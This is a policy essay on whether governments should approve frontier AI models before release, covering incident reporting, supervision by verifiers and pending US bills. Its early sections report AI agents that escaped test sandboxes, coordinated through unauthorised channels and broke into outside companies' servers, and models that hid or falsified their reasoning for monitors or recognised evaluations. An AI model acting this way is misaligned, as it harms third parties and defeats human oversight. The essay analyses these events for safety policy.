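*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The article also reports that some models had learned to hide their reasoning or to write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

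Some employees think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell products built with them. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected to the idea behind the internal-use option, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

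The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Still, two dozen sources is a large number for such a story, and neither company denied having much stronger models internally. The summer's incidents also make the employees' fears about control more credible.

### The breaches of July

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well its models could hack. The test had 898 very difficult tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks escaped from their isolated environment, shared notes through a channel nobody had given them, and searched other companies' systems for the answers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data.

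OpenAI (2026) first attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The prototype did most of the damage. Sol, which played a smaller part, had gone on general sale on 9 July, two days before the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it had run the test without the safeguards that protect its public products. In a later experiment, attempts to compromise infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer when a model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT.

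OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, a team saw agents using the unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the agents until 19 July.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found that its models had broken into three organisations. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with an outside firm that ran the test environment. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, so the models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise.

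Each break-in involved a different model. Opus 4.7, a commercial model, obtained login details and several hundred rows of a company's data, and continued after identifying the target as real. Mythos 5, which Anthropic sold to vetted customers, briefly considered that it might be on the real internet, then rejected that possibility. An unreleased research model stopped once it identified its target as real. One incident per model is weak evidence that newer models behave better. The earliest break-in happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover any of them until late July, and the two victims it had reached by the end of that month had not noticed anything.

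Government testers have also seen models take unsanctioned actions. Britain's AISI recorded 19 during its own cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

All of the break-ins at outside companies happened during safety tests, not while staff were using a model for ordinary work. Some of the models were on sale or soon would be. The risk came from running a very capable model with weak safeguards and poor containment, which companies do both before and after launch.

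### What each rule would have revealed

The table shows what officials or the public would have learned about each model's part in the breaches under four kinds of rule. OpenAI published its account on 21 July and Anthropic on 30 July.

| Model | Check at launch | Report at release | Notice to the EU | California's quarterly summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research prototype | No launch, so no check | None | Nothing about behaviour, and perhaps no notice | About 1 October |
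| GPT-5.6 Sol | At most the warning signs of May and June | Nothing, since the launch came before the breach | Nothing about behaviour | About 1 October |
| Opus 4.7 | A breach only if it came first and somebody read the logs | Nothing until Anthropic found the breach in July | Nothing about behaviour | About 1 October |
| Mythos 5 | The same | Nothing in June; a successor's report took account of the incidents on 1 September | Nothing about behaviour | About 1 October |
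| Anthropic's research model | No launch, so no check | None | Nothing about behaviour, and perhaps no notice | About 1 October |

The dates for California assume the default three-month schedule. The summaries might also leave out the breaches, because they cover assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a company could argue that a safety test isn't internal use. Even if the October summary described the breaches in full, officials would have read about OpenAI's case ten weeks after the public did.

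The system card for Mythos 5 shows how a report at release can be honest but wrong. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the card's summary, changing its description of the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document. The earliest break-in had happened two months before this correction, but the company didn't know about it. Anthropic took the incidents into account in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a month after making them public.

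GPT-5.6 is a more encouraging case. OpenAI reported in its system card at launch that the model had set off a security alert at AISI, a small version of what happened at Hugging Face two days later. Officials who checked the model at launch and could demand changes might have made OpenAI tighten its tests. But they would have had to treat one odd result among many as a reason to inspect the company's test environment, which is a lot to expect.

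Rules on incidents fit these events better than rules on release. Under the EU Code's five-day limit, OpenAI's first report would have been due around 25 July and Anthropic's around 29 July, close to when the companies publicly disclosed the breaches. California allows 15 days, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so the breaches may not qualify. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and testing, which suggests a gap in the existing law.

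No reporting deadline could have helped while the companies didn't know what their models were doing. Anthropic didn't know for about three months, and thezvi reasonably asks how the company can be confident that its monitoring would catch something worse. OpenAI had the necessary tools but wasn't using them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The intrusion took days, so quarterly summaries would come too late to stop a similar attack, though they could inform later policy.

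Voluntary publication did more than any of the four rules would have. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, which found breaches that had gone unnoticed since April. A rule requiring developers to report incidents only to officials, in confidence, could lose this benefit unless the officials warned other developers.

### Would a stricter release check keep models inside longer?

Critics of approval before launch argue that it would worsen the problem of internal use. Suppose staff start using a model on day 0, and the company would normally launch it on day 42. If a rule requires a 90-day review that can start on day 0, the company has the model to itself for 90 days instead of 42. During the extra 48 days, outsiders can't find its flaws by using it, and competitors and academics can't study it. The company can also run research agents on the chips that would have served customers.

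However, a company keeps using a model internally after releasing it. Its researchers would have had the model on day 43 with or without the rule, so the rule mainly lengthens their head start over everyone else. Risky internal work increases only if the company uses the spare chips for it or becomes less careful because no customers are watching.

More worryingly, a company might skip the launch altogether. If a release requires months of review and internal use requires almost nothing, it may be easier to keep the best model in-house and sell what it produces, such as software or scientific results. Mills reports that some people already see this as a solution to the safety problem. A release rule might never apply to a model used this way.

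Commercial pressure strongly encourages companies to release their models. In September both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and Anthropic has since done so. Investors who paid for expensive training runs will want the company to sell the results, and customers can move to a rival that offers something better. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that on 28 May, seven weeks after limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners, Anthropic announced that it would offer comparable cyber skills to all its customers within weeks. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Under that pressure, a leading company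 is unlikely to hold back its best model for long, but a release rule is also unlikely to slow down training.

The evidence so far gives the critics little support. In the clearest case of officials delaying an American release, they held back GPT-5.6 by at most 13 days. OpenAI's prototype and Anthropic's Model 2 stayed internal although no law required approval to release them. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because of its own findings about the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI was promising a broad release soon, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers.

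China has had the strictest pre-release check for the longest, and the known ways around it lead to earlier release elsewhere, for instance by publishing a model's weights. But Chinese officials mainly check what a chatbot says, which a developer can fix by adjusting the model. An American or European regulator that could refuse a model for being too capable would give a company much more reason to keep the model for internal use. No such regulator exists yet, so this argument is plausible but untested. Testing it would require knowing when staff first used each model, which companies don't usually disclose, though Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

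Supporters of stricter checks can reply that delay protects the public even if it prolongs internal use. A few thousand employees, whom the company can identify and monitor, are less likely to include a criminal than hundreds of millions of customers. Delay also gives the company time to build safeguards and defenders time to repair their systems. Anthropic said it decided to offer Mythos-level models widely because of "swift progress" on safeguards since April. Monitored internal use can also improve safety by exposing problems, as it did when OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways that the tests had missed.

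This reply is convincing for misuse by outsiders, because that danger grows with the number of people who have access. It does not apply to theft or to a model acting on its own, since both can happen before release. A government worried about all three dangers would need rules that apply before launch as well as at launch.

A stricter check would also mean more testing, and the breaches happened during testing. Testers run a model thousands of times, with its safeguards reduced, on tasks that reward persistence. After July, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It now asks every organisation that tests them with reduced cyber safeguards to seal the test environment, confirm the seal before each test, tell the model explicitly what it must not touch, and monitor it as it works. A law that required longer tests without similar precautions would give models more chances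 to break out.

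## Should governments approve models before release?

Under EU law and the American state laws, the developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release, and officials can object afterwards. Approval before launch would put the officials' decision first. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would require this or something close to it.

### The case for approval

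Fines and lawsuits come after the harm. That is acceptable when a company can repair the damage or pay for it, but no payment would undo an epidemic engineered with a model's help. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this objection to OpenAI's proposed federal law, which relies on disclosure and liability even for the worst outcomes.

Some releases also can't be reversed. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but no developer can delete copies of a model's weights that other people have downloaded. A government that wanted to require approval for only one kind of release should probably choose the publication of weights, although its rule wouldn't stop people from downloading weights that a foreign company had published.

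Developers have a financial reason to release too early. Suppose that a company worth $300 billion would earn an extra $500 million by skipping a month of tests, and that skipping them adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $1 billion, twice the gain. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $300 million and the early launch looks profitable. Larger fines wouldn't help, because a bankrupt company can't pay them. Compulsory insurance might help if insurers were willing to sell it.

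Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that waits alone loses customers to rivals that don't. An approval rule makes all of them wait. This may be one reason Anthropic proposed in June that the government should be able to block or reverse releases that fail its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

Requiring approval also gives companies a reason to produce better evidence. Under a disclosure law, a company that has done little testing can report that and still release its model. If too little evidence would keep the model off the market, the company will pay for better tests.

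### The case against

An authority that approves models needs a reliable way to tell safe ones from dangerous ones, and for some of the worst dangers nobody has one. OpenAI's plan covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and models that improve themselves. According to Khan, there is no accepted way to measure the last two. Officials who can't measure a danger have to rely on their own judgment, so the approval of almost any model could depend on how cautious the official is. Supporters of approval can fairly reply that ignorance is a poor reason to leave the decision to the seller. That reply justifies an outside check, but officials would still have no clear basis for setting the pass mark.

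Few people can assess frontier models, and many of them work for the companies a regulator would judge. Khan estimates that an early House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects experts' salaries to strain that budget more than computing power would. But there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team would not need to be large.

Waiting has drawbacks too. Chinese reviews can add months to a launch, and the American government's request delayed GPT-5.6 by up to 13 days. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Sam Altman wrote on the day of the limited release that OpenAI had been planning an open one. His post makes it more likely that the request caused most of the delay, rather than unfinished testing. Two weeks matter little to most customers, but a six-month review of every model would also delay better security tools for hospitals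 and banks.

Requiring approval can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If an application costs $20 million to prepare, a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.2% of it on the application, while a company with $50 million spends 40%. Legislators can exempt small companies, but an exempt company can still build a dangerous model.

The federal reviews of 2026 made the fear of political abuse more concrete. A government with unwritten powers could delay a critic's model and approve a supporter's quickly, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) asks the administration to explain within 30 days how it decides that a model is risky enough to restrict. In October, *The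 Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described a "de facto" licensing system under an unpublished framework, which left the public unsure which models it covered.

One of the five senators, Adam Schiff, has since introduced a bill that would make approval compulsory. His two positions are consistent if the problem is secrecy rather than approval itself, because a statute can require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in September between senators of both parties about letting the government block unsafe models and letting companies challenge those decisions in federal court. A right to challenge would make abuse harder, but a judge reviewing a classified test of hacking ability would probably defer to the officials who ran it.

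### How far does the comparison with medicines hold?

People who favour approval often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has studied the agency for decades. The paper defines approval regulation as minimum requirements for experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

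The comparison holds in several ways. Drug companies know more about their products than doctors or patients do, and they gain from selling early. Before the FDA will approve a new drug, the company normally has to test it in people in stages, from a small group up to hundreds or thousands. Much of what doctors know about medicines comes from studies that companies ran only because they needed approval. Approval is also only one part of a longer process, since the FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects afterwards and can withdraw a drug.

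Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless conclude that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. One problem is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule at a stated dose for a stated illness, whereas the same AI weights can reach customers with different filters, tools and instructions, as with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Another problem is uncertainty about the harms. A drug regulator knows to look for liver damage and can estimate from a trial how common it is, but nobody can confidently list the ways a new model might cause harm, let alone estimate their probabilities.

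They also point out that harm from AI can spread beyond the user and that several companies may share responsibility for it. For example, a developer might train the model, a second company fine-tune it and a third connect it to a payment system, so the licence applicant may not control the risk.

The danger to people who never used the model makes testing harder, but it also strengthens the argument for some kind of approval. A patient can accept a drug's side effects in the hope of a cure, but the neighbours of somebody building a weapon with a model's help never agreed to the risk.

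A model's benefits are also hard to assess before release. The FDA approves drugs with serious side effects if they do enough good for a particular illness. Similarly, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, accepts safeguards if they are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A trial can measure both the benefits and the risks of a cancer drug, but no trial can do so for a general-purpose model, because its benefits depend on how customers later decide to use it.

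Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and better tests, which could make some of these problems manageable later.

### What can one test establish?

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, such as by having it complete a simulated attack, but it is much harder to prove that a model won't do something.

If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day. This is tolerable if a failure means a rude answer, but not if a single failure could kill thousands of people. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need about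 three billion clean trials.

The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and that assumption is getting weaker. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Drug trials have no equivalent problem because, although patients may guess that they are taking a placebo, a drug can't recognize that it is being tested.

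The model may have behaved just as it would have without suspecting a test, but the finding leaves testers with little evidence about what it does when it suspects nothing. Suppose they run 1,000 such tests without a failure, and the model shows no suspicion in 40 of them. If they trust only those 40, they can rule out a failure rate above roughly 7%, compared with 0.3% for the full set. Even in those 40, the model might have suspected a test without writing that down, because AISI also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

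Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as Anthropic did when it replayed a week of its staff's coding requests. They can also compare the results with the model's behaviour after release, but that is too late to inform the launch decision.

An approval can also go out of date when the developer improves the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, when customers connect it to new tools, or when attackers find new ways past its filters. The law has to define which changes need a new approval. Developers may delay security fixes to avoid the queue if too many changes need one, but if too few do, the approved version will soon be one that nobody uses. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which requires reports rather than approval, requires a new report when a developer significantly changes how it deploys a model in a way that calls for a new risk assessment.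 Its examples include adding a feature and releasing weights, so a company that published the weights of a model it already sold would probably have to file a new report.

### Who would have to act, and what if the reviewer is late?

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The bill relies on private bodies called independent verification organisations to check developers, rather than on government testing.

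OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require testing but not government approval. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a launch, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed the deadline set by law, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could launch without penalty.

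The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would not require a government test before launch. It would require developers to publish a report before or at deployment, as California does, and also to send officials an unredacted copy, which California does not require. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California's law does. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would last 45 days if provisional or 90 days if final.

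Trahan's revised version also lets the government block dangerous models and relies on private verifiers, but sets no binding federal safety standards. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow.

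| Proposal | Before release | Can the government stop a release? | If the reviewer is late | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developer obtains approval | Yes, by withholding approval | The launch waits, unless the law provides otherwise | Introduced 3 December |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI tests the model | No | Developer may launch | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developer publishes its report by launch day | Only by emergency order | No effect on the launch | Introduced 23 July |
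| FRONTIER Act, revised | Developer needs no approval | Yes, if the model is dangerous | The launch presumably goes ahead | Put forward by Trahan |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model | Yes | The launch presumably waits for the test | Discussion draft |

The usefulness of a compulsory test could depend on the rule for late reviews. If five developers each release a model every two months, CAISI will receive 30 models a year. If it can finish only 20 on time, OpenAI's rule would let the other ten launch without a completed test. Khan objects that the requirement would therefore be weakest when the agency was most overloaded. Under an approval rule, the ten models would have to wait, and officials would bear few of the consequences of the delay. As a compromise, Khan suggests that a missed deadline lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

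Deadlines can do harm even when reviewers meet them. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely than others to have safety problems later. Officials under pressure to finish reviewing a model by a deadline could make similar mistakes.

A federal law could also weaken existing state requirements. OpenAI's blueprint would override state laws on the same risks, and Khan warns that this could happen years before CAISI had working tests to replace them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it would have overridden so many state laws. The three bills under consideration in December would leave stronger state laws in force.

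None of these bills has passed. The MONITOR Act was introduced on 3 December, a month before the current Congress ends, according to Targeted News Service. The July bill is H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy. If it passed, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

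### Should the duties begin earlier?

Requiring approval before release does not address theft, internal use or accidents during testing. Legislators could instead impose duties earlier, such as when a training run passes a compute threshold or when a developer first uses the model internally. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems carry out the research behind their successors. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development.

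If approval were required early, officials would be judging an unfinished model that might change every day and might not have safeguards yet. A veto at that stage would give the state control over research that might never lead to a product. Early tests can also miss a great deal. A government team given the same 24 hours as Anthropic's own reviewers of Mythos Preview would probably have done no better.

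But an early duty can require precautions rather than proof that the model is safe. Precautions that make sense for any very capable model include secure storage for the weights, a sealed test environment, limited permissions, and staff who watch the model and can stop it. An inspector can check these without knowing exactly what the model can do. These precautions would also have addressed the poor containment behind the July breaches more directly than a test result would have.

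The trigger would have to be an event that leaves a record. The first time a model runs as an agent with access to the company's code would qualify, because it will appear in the company's access logs, but "extensive" internal use would not. A company could still falsify its logs, but that is a much clearer offence than interpreting "extensive" in its own favour.

### Supervising the company instead of each model

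Bank regulators examine how a bank manages its risks, keep watching it, and step in when something looks wrong, but they don't approve every loan. Several American proposals would treat AI developers similarly. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them at every company. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force also gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

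The July FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed version. It would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Each developer would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to records, staff and systems. The verifier would continuously assess how well the developer manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use.

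| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Verifier reports to the government and the company at the same time | At least every 6 months |
| Company tells the verifier how it will fix any problems | 14 days after receiving the report |
| Verifier judges whether the fixes are adequate | 7 more days |
| Company responds to the government and publishes a redacted report | 30 days after receiving the report |
| Verifier reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | 7 days after reaching that conclusion |
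| Verifier refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary | 72 hours after reaching that conclusion |

This avoids some of the problems with testing at a single moment. The verifier doesn't have to decide when an update becomes a new model, and it can see models the company never releases. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who welcomed outside evaluation as a way to get "actual insight into labs-as-entities and their internal deployments".

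However, supervisors can find a problem and still fail to stop it. After reviewing Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Private verifiers might be even weaker, because each company would choose its own, and a verifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

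It would also take time to start. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, officials would have until the end of June to write the rules for verifiers. Even if they licensed the first verifier that day, the largest developers could wait until mid-2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of 2028.

The bill gives verifiers some reasons to be strict. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it cleared turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The government can also order an extra assessment at any time. Another option is for Congress to use government examiners, as the SAFE AI draft does. Khan thinks this might be quicker to set up than a new private industry, and easier to keep independent, because there are so few frontier developers.

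The Hugging Face breach shows why it matters how closely supervisors work with developers. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff saw agents using an unauthorised channel. A verifier that reported twice a year might not have mentioned this until the autumn, whereas an examiner working alongside the team might have heard within days. But OpenAI's employees let the tests continue, so an examiner would also have needed the judgment to object and the power to stop the run.

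Supervision and approval can also work together. Examiners who already know a company's models and safeguards could clear a routine update in a day and reserve long reviews for irreversible releases, such as publishing the weights of a model shown to be capable of helping build a weapon.
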